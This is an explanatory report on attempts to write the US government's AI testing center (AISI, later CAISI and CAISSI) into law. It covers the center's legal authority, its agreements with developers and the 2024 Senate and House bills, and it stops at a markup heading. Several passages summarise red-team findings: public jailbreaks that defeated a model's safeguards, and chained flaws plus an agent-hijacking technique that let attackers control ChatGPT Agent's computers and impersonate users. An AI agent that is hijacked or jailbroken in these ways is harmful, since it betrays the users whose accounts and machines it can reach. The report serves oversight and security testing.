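# Efforts to write the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI, into law

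## What is the center that Congress has been asked to establish by law?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's office for testing advanced artificial intelligence. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice. Congress gives it about $10 million a year but has never passed a law establishing it, so it exists only by decision of the executive branch. Members of Congress proposed bills to codify the office, or establish it in statute, in 2024 and again in 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026.

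Because the names have changed so often, it is simplest to call the office "the center" wherever the date does not matter.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced AISI on 1 November 2023 in a speech at the US Embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* quotes her as saying the institute would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Its job was to support the Commerce Department's new responsibilities under an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week. The Department of Commerce (2023) said in a press release that the institute would help write standards for testing AI models and for keeping them safe and secure. It would also work on standards for authenticating content made by AI, and give researchers environments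 in which to test for emerging risks.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said NIST was chosen to house the institute because of its long history of developing standards. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, cited its existing expertise and its ability to bring companies, civil society and other agencies together. NIST's standards are voluntary, and it has no power to fine an AI developer or hold back a product, so an institute inside it would have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

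Most of what the center does by consent is test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The center's page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the testing at "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

### One test, from agreement to feedback

The center signed its first agreements with AI developers on 29 August 2024, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set up a framework for AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. AISI planned to suggest ways for the companies to make the models safer.

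AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, and "the UK institute" from here on) had access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that might make the model look weaker than it was. They changed prompts and software environments to remove those faults. Then they ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote them up, correcting a few more bugs along the way. The trial round matters because ordinary users have months to learn how to use a model well, and a test that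 skips this learning will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of answering a single question. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools, with a record of any steps so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The program ran that action as a command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record, and sent everything back to the model. The program repeated this until the model reached the goal or used up its allowance.

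The tests covered four areas, and for comparison the testers ran three similar models: the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two from OpenAI. AISI's own results were these:

- **Biology.** On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, the model scored well below human experts in every category tried except one, reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software to help, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.
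- **Cybersecurity.** The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model.
- **AI development.** The model had to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models. On a scale where 0% is no improvement and 100% is the most that humans had managed, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model.
- **Safeguards.** AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In most cases they worked.

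The cybersecurity results differ by one challenge out of 40, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The testers also spent far less on running the model than a person would have cost for the same work, so a determined user with a bigger budget might have got more out of it. The jailbreak finding looks more reliable to me than the others, since the UK institute reached the same conclusion with a partly different set of attacks.

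AISI and the UK institute gave their findings to Anthropic before the release and published them on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The decision to release the model remained Anthropic's. The technical report includes a disclaimer that its results should not be read as indicating whether the model "is safe or appropriate for release".

A later case shows more clearly what a company does with the feedback. In July 2025 the center's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI describes the test in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The staff found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control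 the computers the agent had access to in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report. OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but its account of the flaws and the fix is specific enough to count as evidence that such testing sometimes does.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't prevent testers from measuring what it can do. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes.

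### Guidance and foreign models

The center also writes voluntary guidance for AI developers. In July 2024 NIST published the institute's first draft guidance, on how developers can evaluate and reduce risks from their models. More recently, the center asked companies, academics and security researchers for advice on protecting AI agents from attack, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

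The third part of the center's job is to assess foreign models. It can often do this without the developer's consent, because several leading Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and earlier compared models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, with leading American ones. It is also responsible for looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems, and for tracking how widely people adopt foreign AI.

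### Three names, one office

| Name | Short form | In use |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | AISI | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISI | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | Since autumn 2026 |

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a reform of the existing institute, with a new emphasis on innovation and national security, and kept the center inside NIST.

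The center's third name followed an executive order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order made the new term the federal government's preferred one in official documents and communications. The center was using its new name by 8 November, when an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the office had been called CAISI "until recently".

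The center has remained one continuous body through its changes of name. The list of functions on the CAISSI page matches the list in Lutnick's 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a particular NIST laboratory. The stated mission changed with the first change of name, but the center continued testing and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to codify the center, said at a hearing in early 2026 that AISI and CAISI had "many of the same functions". According to MeriTalk, he concluded that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency for the same work.

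### What it would take to codify the center

To do what Obernolte wants, Congress has to pass a bill. A member introduces it in the House or the Senate, and it goes to the committee that handles its subject, which for the center is the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee. Most bills get no further. If the committee's chair chooses to take up a bill, the members hold a markup, a meeting where they amend it and vote on whether to send it to the floor. The whole chamber then votes on it if the chamber's leaders find time. The other chamber must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill that hasn't become law by the end of the two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

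Floor time is scarce, so sponsors of small bills look for a large one to attach them to. They favor the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Congress often finishes it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Those weeks can be the last chance to pass a bill writing the center into law before the two-year Congress ends and the bill expires.

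An authorization of appropriations is a law that states how much money Congress may later provide for a purpose, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million for the center, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even if the draft became law, the center could not spend any of that sum until Congress appropriated it. In late June 2026 the House Science Committee marked up a narrower measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the center in law. Some lawmakers hoped to raise the authorized amount at that meeting, but a House procedural rule stopped them.

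Congress can also fund an office that no statute establishes, as it does with the center. The center receives its $10 million, but its responsibilities were "not currently codified" when Transformer examined them in mid-2026, and neither federal officials nor AI companies had any legal duty to act on its findings. The Associated Press found it in much the same state in November, with only an acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center has no statute of its own specifying whom it should report to.

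## What legal authority has the center relied on without its own statute?

A federal office needs legal authority to act, but the law granting it doesn't have to name the office. The center uses powers that Congress gave to NIST and the commerce secretary, some of them decades before anyone proposed an AI safety institute. These powers are broad enough to cover the testing, research and guidance the center has done so far. But they don't let the center compel AI developers to cooperate, and they don't prevent the secretary from closing it.

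### NIST's founding law

NIST's founding law, or "organic act", dates from 1901, and Congress has amended it many times. The current version, in the U.S. Code, makes NIST a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" within the Commerce Department. It authorizes the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" for the law's purposes, and lists functions and activities at length.

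Artificial intelligence isn't on the list, but several items fit the center's work. NIST may develop methods for testing equipment and systems, do research on computer security, and advise government and industry on technical problems. It may cooperate with other governments and foreign scientific institutions, which covers the joint testing with the UK institute. It may also sign contracts and research agreements, and in 2022 Congress widened that power to include "other transactions" on whatever terms NIST considers appropriate. NIST's general functions are probably enough for the center to assess a Chinese open-weight model, since it can download the model without signing anything.

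NIST's listed functions are mostly to assist, advise and cooperate. It may certify measuring apparatus and reference materials, but nothing on the list lets it declare a company's AI model safe or unsafe to sell. When Congress has wanted NIST to have the power to compel, it has passed a separate law. One example is the National Construction Safety Team Act, which the Department of Commerce's internal order *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016) includes among NIST's responsibilities. The act lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a building failure and inspect the records, but they have no comparable right to enter an AI company and inspect a model.

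### Section 22A, on AI standards

The most specific authority is section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. § 278h-1). Congress added it through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of that year's defense bill and took effect on 1 January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the 2020 act as arguably the most expansive AI law Congress had passed by May 2025.

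Section 22A requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying it, and support standards for detecting bias. It also allows the director to support research and voluntary standards on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their ability to withstand attack, and on benchmarks and auditing methods. In 2022 Congress added an option to set up testbeds, including ones that examine how AI systems fail or come under attack. These optional powers easily cover testing whether a model will help with hacking or whether a jailbreak defeats its safeguards.

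NIST's duties under section 22A (what it "shall" do) are mainly about standards and guidelines, while the model testing for which the center is best known is optional (what it "may" do). The difference matters a good deal for the center's security, because a secretary could stop the testing, give the standards work to another part of NIST, and still comply with the law.

Under section 22A, the director may support "institutes" that advance the science of measuring AI. These are the National AI Research Institutes, a research network supported by the National Science Foundation. They are unrelated to the AI Safety Institute, which was created almost three years after the section became law.

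In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NIST's director to continue supporting the development of AI and to carry out the activities of the 2020 act. The provision appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Artificial intelligence*. NIST therefore had a standing instruction from Congress to work on AI before President Biden issued any order on the subject.

Another part of NIST has a standard contract for testing companies' models. The *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* cites the organic act and section 22A as its legal authority. Under the contract, a developer gives NIST access to a chatbot, and NIST has people try it out and records the conversations. Either side can withdraw on 30 days' notice, and the developer must acknowledge that the testing is not for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". The center's own agreements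 may have different terms, but the contract is good evidence that NIST believes the two laws allow it to test a model that a company offers.

### The secretary's power to organize the department

Neither law establishes a center for testing AI, so the Commerce Department had to create one. Its power to do so comes from *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950* (1950), which President Truman sent to Congress that March and which took effect in May. The plan transferred nearly all the functions of the department's officers and agencies to the secretary. The secretary can assign any of those functions to any officer, agency or employee of the department, and can move staff, property and unspent money along with them.

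The Department of Commerce's 2016 order cites the 1950 plan and delegates the secretary's functions under the NIST Act to NIST's director, who can pass them on to any NIST employee. An office can therefore exercise powers granted by Congress even if Congress has never mentioned it.

The department can close an office in the same way. The Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), an order, created an Office of Advanced Manufacturing and abolished NIST's Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology, whose functions went to one of the agency's laboratories. NIST's director signed the order and the department's chief financial officer approved it. Secretaries have also used the power to reassign the functions of the whole Bureau of Foreign and Domestic Commerce, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile.

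The secretary can't give the center powers the department doesn't have. A reorganization can change the center's name, priorities or place in the department, but it can't give the center new power over AI companies. Congress would have to pass a law to grant that power or to guarantee that the center will continue to exist.

### Why the center outlived Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris announced the institute. The order appears in the U.S. Code (2024) as a note under the National AI Initiative Act, but this did not make it part of the statute. The order was an instruction from a president to his officials, and a later president could withdraw it.

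Biden gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines for developing safe and secure AI. The work included a companion to NIST's risk management framework, covering AI that generates text or images, and guidance on writing secure software for such systems. NIST also had to begin work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity or biology. It had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help make testing environments available. The deadline explains why the department released the institute's first draft guidance in July 2024. The headline on that release, reproduced in a NIST bulletin, mentioned the 270 days.

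In the order, Biden also told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. This power was much stronger than anything in NIST's own statutes, but it belonged to the secretary, and the institute never held it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. NIST describes the institute as "established following" the order, which never mentions an AI safety institute. The parts of the order that concerned NIST told officials how to use powers they already had. After the revocation, NIST still had its statutory powers, and the Commerce Department's decision to set up the institute still stood. Closing it would have taken a separate decision by the department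 or a refusal by Congress to fund it.

That separate decision was a real possibility. Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The institute kept working in the meantime and announced a new research agreement with a private company in February.

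### The agreements with AI developers

In August 2024, the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that recorded what each side intended to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST, testing under the memoranda would build on Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to his administration. The order was revoked within five months of the signing.

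By May 2026 the center had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. NIST identifies those priorities as Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. Congress had no part in the change. The lack of a statute probably made it easier for two administrations with very different views of AI safety to use the same office. It also meant the companies had no assurance that the terms they accepted in 2024 would last.

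The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after a model's release, along with other research. They also support testing in classified environments. This goes somewhat beyond the center's role as published by NIST, which is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably take a larger role in the classified work. NIST calls any changes a company makes to its product afterwards "voluntary product improvements".

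The May announcement calls these documents "agreements" without specifying their legal form, and the Commerce Department later removed material about them from its website. The form matters because a company that signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) gets statutory protections, while a company that signs a memorandum has to rely on the memorandum's terms and on general law.

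### How a CRADA works: the Scale AI agreement

Congress created the CRADA in 1986 to help federal laboratories do research with outside partners. The rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code. An agency may let its laboratory directors sign CRADAs with companies, universities, nonprofits or other government bodies. Each agreement must cover specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject the agreement or require changes.

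Both sides may contribute staff, equipment, services and intellectual property. The partner may also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The laboratory can use the partner's money to hire people for the project outside its agency's usual limits on staff numbers. This could help an office with a small budget, but it would be awkward if the money came from a company whose models the office was testing.

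The secrecy rules are likely to matter most to an AI developer. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner. If the joint research produces information of the same kind, the laboratory can withhold it for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests. A company can therefore show government researchers valuable material at less risk, but outsiders may have to wait years to see the findings.

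The center's agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies AI training data, is a CRADA, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms. When the institute announced the agreement in February 2025, FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Under the terms Scale announced, the company and the institute would design tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale run the tests on their models and decide whether to share the results with the institute. The CRADA created obligations only for Scale and the institute, so it did not require developers to have their models tested.

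Their first joint product was DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale published on 28 October 2026, some 20 months after the announcement. Scale contributed its experience in building tests. According to its head of policy, Max Fenkell, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together. The test's 600 questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, or knowledge that someone could use to make useful or dangerous materials. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, though the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered questions even after classing them as potentially dual-use.

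These figures come from Scale, which hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields and does business with the industry whose models it evaluates. The CRADA law requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest standards for their own employees but has no equivalent requirement for the outside partner, so any safeguard against the partner's conflicts would have to be in the agreement itself.

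The center has also used a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for a narrower purpose. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced joint research with the nonprofit, which develops open-source software for secure computing between organizations.

### What the center cannot require

None of these laws lets the center compel a developer to submit a model for testing, demand documents or internal test results, or delay a release while it finishes its work. Other parts of the Commerce Department have coercive powers, most obviously over exports, but the center doesn't hold them. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed federal AI law in June 2025, it found no statute that gave any agency broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI.

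The center has some informal leverage because a developer may want early warning of a flaw, or good relations with a government that is also a large customer. Such incentives can work well while both sides want the arrangement, but they are likely to be weakest when the developer expects bad results or is racing to release a model before a competitor.

### Which authorities have expired

These powers are still in force, and the organic act, the 1950 reorganization plan and the general authority to sign CRADAs have no end date. One provision of the CRADA law expired in 2005, but it concerned license waivers at nuclear weapons laboratories and has no bearing on AI. Some deadlines in section 22A have passed, including one for the voluntary risk management framework, but NIST must still update that framework.

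The authorization of appropriations in section 22A has expired. Congress authorized up to $64 million for all of NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. It reserved none of this money for the center. The lapse has not cut off the center's funding, since Congress can appropriate funds without a current authorization.

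## What did the 2024 Senate and House bills propose?

Two bills proposed in 2024 would have written the center into law. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) in September. A committee in each chamber approved that chamber's bill. Both bills would have kept testing voluntary and given the center no power to regulate. They differed on the center's name, its duties, how long it would last, and what could happen to the information companies gave it.

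### The Senate bill as introduced

Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Young is an Indiana Republican. They introduced their bill on 18 April 2024 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn, and Hickenlooper Unveil AI Innovation Act* (2024). The bill eventually had nine sponsors: four Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema. The Democrats included Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader controlled which bills reached the floor.

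The original text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have given the under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, who is also NIST's director, one year to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The section requiring the institute didn't mention AISI, which was already more than five months old. NIST would presumably have complied by designating the existing office as the required institute.

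The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems, to help the government adopt AI, and to promote technical standards and innovation. Several of its twenty functions were things AISI was already preparing to do, such as measurement research into the safety of models and "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations". The institute would also have gone beyond those plans by studying how a model's behavior might change after someone retrained it and writing guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm.

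The bill would also have given the institute its own director and some of the practical powers of an independent office. The director could have hired staff, signed contracts and accepted gifts from private sources. Gifts could have supplemented a small budget, but the most likely donors included the companies whose models the institute would test. The bill required the director to avoid conflicts of interest and banned gifts from foreign governments, but not from AI developers.

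Under a separate section, NIST, acting through the institute's director and working with the Energy Department, would have run a program to test foundation models that developers volunteered. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The program would have measured accuracy and bias, checked for unexpected behavior, and identified situations in which a model could pose risks.

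The bill did not require developers to take part. It also gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and the director had no existing enforcement authority over AI.

### The Senate Commerce markup of 31 July 2024

The committee had planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it from that meeting, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). By late July, Cantwell was negotiating over the agenda with Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's ranking Republican. Cruz opposed the institute as a step toward European-style regulation and had filed dozens of amendments.

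One amendment, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced the whole bill. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) describes the amendment's main provision as a 10-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and in his administration's "AI Bill of Rights". The amendment would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

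The committee had 33 bills to consider at its markup on 31 July. Cantwell and Young first offered a substitute, a complete new text of their bill, which the committee published as an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Senators then proposed changes to the substitute.

Cruz tried and failed to remove the provision establishing the institute. AISI already operated under NIST's general powers, so that vote was more about whether the institute would be permanent than whether it would exist. Cruz also failed to pass an amendment that would have stopped the president from regulating or overseeing the AI industry without explicit authorization from Congress. MeriTalk reported that several of his failed amendments targeted Biden's order.

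The committee defeated the Republican amendments mostly along party lines, according to DLA Piper. Senators rejected one of them, which would have barred a type of assessment from AI development, 14–12, according to Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-made summaries of public meetings. Citizen Portal isn't a strong source, but the figure is plausible because the committee's own record shows the same split on a broadband amendment that day.

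The committee then approved S. 4178 by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the chair judges which side has won, so there is no list of who supported the bill. The committee passed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers computing resources, by a roll call vote of 19–7. Opponents of S. 4178 didn't force a recorded vote, which is weaker evidence of support than a lopsided tally would have been. Still, three of the committee's Republicans (Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi) had sponsored the bill.

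### The amendments that got in

Cruz won at least one change to the bill, a provision that became section 304 of the committee's text. Transformer and MeriTalk both mention this provision, but Transformer reported that several of his amendments passed, while MeriTalk described one.

Section 304 would have required the president, acting through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to issue a "technology directive" on AI within seven days of enactment. The directive would have prohibited federal agencies from adopting any policy or guidance that encouraged any of 13 listed ideas. The first nine concern race and sex in general, and include the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". Cruz's proposed replacement for the whole bill had contained similar language, so part of his proposal remained even though the moratorium did not.

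The last four ideas concern AI. Agencies could no longer have encouraged developers to design systems "in an equitable way" that prevents unequal effects on protected groups, to alter training data for that purpose, or to assess such effects before releasing a product. They also could not have encouraged agencies to check developers' data for what the government considers bias or misinformation.

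This would have been awkward for NIST, because section 22A of its founding law requires it to support standards for detecting bias in AI. NIST could perhaps have published ways of measuring bias without recommending that anyone use them to make a system fairer, but the line between the two would have been hard to draw, and the bill gave no guidance on where to draw it.

Section 305, another late section of the bill, dealt with "temporary fellows", meaning contractors, consultants and other people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before a fellow started AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would both have had to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. Inspectors general would have audited the arrangements every year and reported who was paying the fellows. In his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee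 published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz complained that AI companies "systematically place former employees inside the government". Section 305 fits that complaint, but it is unclear whether he proposed it.

Some amendments had little to do with the dispute over regulation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, filed one with the Senate Commerce Committee that ended by mentioning the difficulty of finding "expertise in outdated code bases". The same phrase appears in the approved text's list of possible prize competitions for AI research, so the committee probably adopted his amendment.

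### What the committee's version changed

The committee's text would have added the institute to NIST's founding law as a new section 22B, directly after the section on AI standards. NIST would have had 90 days to establish it, instead of a year. In other respects, the institute would have been considerably smaller than in the April bill.

Its mission shrank to one task, helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The 20 functions became seven:

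- assess AI systems, using public information or information that companies volunteer, and develop best practices for "reliable and secure" AI;
- support red-teaming and coordinate test environments with allies;
- publish tools and guidelines for protecting AI models from attack, including by foreign adversaries;
- set up "blue-teaming", which means helping organizations find and fix weaknesses in their own systems;
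- develop ways of detecting and labeling AI-generated content;
- catalog existing tests of AI systems and check whether they work;
- coordinate with similar bodies abroad.

The first of these would have covered most of what AISI later did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But the explicit instruction to carry out regular capability evaluations had been removed, and "supporting" red-teaming is a weaker duty than performing it.

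The committee's text also changed who would run the voluntary testing program for foundation models. The April bill required NIST to run it through the institute's director. Under the committee's text, NIST and the Energy Department would have run it jointly, with no guaranteed role for the institute. NIST could have assigned its share of the work to the institute or to one of its laboratories.

A lack of money might also have limited the program. The bill made chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats a priority for testing, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have powerful computers and experience with classified work. But NIST would normally have had to reimburse the laboratories for their help, and the bill authorized no particular sum for the institute or for testing.

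The committee's text dropped the institute's power to accept gifts. Instead, the bill would have set up a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could raise private money and pass it to NIST as a whole. The foundation would have had to publish the sources of its support, a safeguard the April bill lacked. NIST could have transferred between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to help run the foundation.

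The text also omitted the provision for the institute's own director. It required "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, pointed this out in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It presumed that the bill meant NIST's director but wanted the wording clarified, because another section uses the same word for the head of the National Science Foundation. The presumption is almost certainly right, since the provision would have become part of NIST's founding law.

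### Secrecy in the Senate bill

The committee's text added strict confidentiality rules for information from companies. A company could have decided which of the material it gave the institute was confidential, and that material would have been exempt from freedom of information requests with no time limit. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), joint research results can be exempt for up to five years.

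Only the company and the institute could have seen the confidential material. NIST could have shared aggregated, anonymized information with other agencies, companies and the public.

Read literally, this would have interfered with the center's work. The center shares some of its testing with the UK institute and with specialists from other US agencies. If a developer marked a model or its test results confidential, the institute could not have given any of these outsiders access. The developer could still have dealt with each of them separately. But because the text made no exception for consent, the institute might have been unable to pass on an alarming result to, say, the Energy Department's nuclear specialists, even with the developer's permission.

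The joint testing program had a similar problem. NIST and the Energy Department would have run it together, but its rule gave access only to the company and NIST, leaving out the Energy Department. This was probably a drafting mistake that senators could have fixed on the floor.

### Related bills at the same markup

The committee approved several other AI bills that day, and three of them would have affected the center's work. The TEST AI Act concerned NIST's facilities for testing AI, and so overlapped with S. 4178. The VET AI Act would have required NIST to write guidelines for outside evaluators who check AI companies' systems, which could have helped private firms take on some of the testing that the institute was too small to do.

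The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act was more demanding. It would have required companies using AI in the most critical applications to carry out detailed risk assessments, Transformer reported. The committee passed this bill by voice vote too. Its members were therefore willing to approve some duties for AI companies, but they kept those duties out of the bill on the institute.

That separation probably helped the institute's bill win industry support. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed S. 4178 in the days before the markup. The bill would have given them a government partner for testing without obliging them to use it.

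### The House bill

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September 2024 with three cosponsors: Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee; Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who was its ranking member; and Ted Lieu, another California Democrat. Because both committee leaders supported it, the bill was very likely to pass. The American Institute of Physics' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists 11 cosponsors in all, eight of them Democrats.

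As introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have established a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", led by NIST's director or someone the director designated. It would have amended the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to create the center, while the Senate committee's version would have amended NIST's founding law. Neither bill mentioned that AISI already existed.

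The center's purposes were to advance the science of measuring AI systems, support NIST's laboratories, help develop voluntary standards, and improve public understanding of AI's risks. It could evaluate models' capabilities over time, research better testing methods (including red-teaming), advise other agencies, and work with allies.

These activities were optional, because the bill listed them as things the center "may" do. A separate, shorter list required NIST to support research on AI risks over several timescales, assess how people might use AI systems in ways that endangered national or economic security, and avoid unnecessary duplication of its laboratories' work. A future NIST director could therefore have ended the evaluations of companies' models and still met the bill's requirements through the required research and assessments.

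The House bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025, about what the center receives now. It named no amount for later years, although the section would have stayed in force for six years. It also made the center's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would not have had to set it up if Congress provided no money.

Two smaller provisions would have made the center easier to oversee. NIST would have had to send Congress an annual report on the center's budget, goals and ways of measuring success. It would also have had to give employees, researchers, companies and the public a confidential and anonymous way to report breaches of scientific integrity. For example, staff could have reported an official who pressed them to soften a test result without giving their own names. The Senate committee's section on the institute had no equivalent.

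### How the House bill kept testing apart from regulation

H.R. 9497 went further than the Senate bill in separating the center from regulators. It ruled out any new enforcement power for NIST and any new regulatory authority for federal, state, local or tribal agencies. It would not have required companies to share data, and it would have barred agencies at every level of government from using information that a company shared for the center's work "to regulate the activity of such entity".

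The House and Senate bills would differ if, for example, a developer volunteered a model and the center found that it gave dangerous help with a chemical weapon. Under the Senate committee's text, the developer could bar a regulator from seeing the relevant material by marking it confidential. Under the House bill, the center could tell the regulator, but the regulator could not use the developer's information as grounds for action against that developer.

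Developers have good reason to want such a rule, because a company is less likely to volunteer a model if the results may be used against it. But the government could learn of a danger and have to find the evidence again another way before acting. The rule covers information that a company "shared" or "provided", so it might not cover a test result that the center produced itself. It is also unclear whether an export control on a model would "regulate the activity" of its developer.

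### The House Science markup of 11 September 2024

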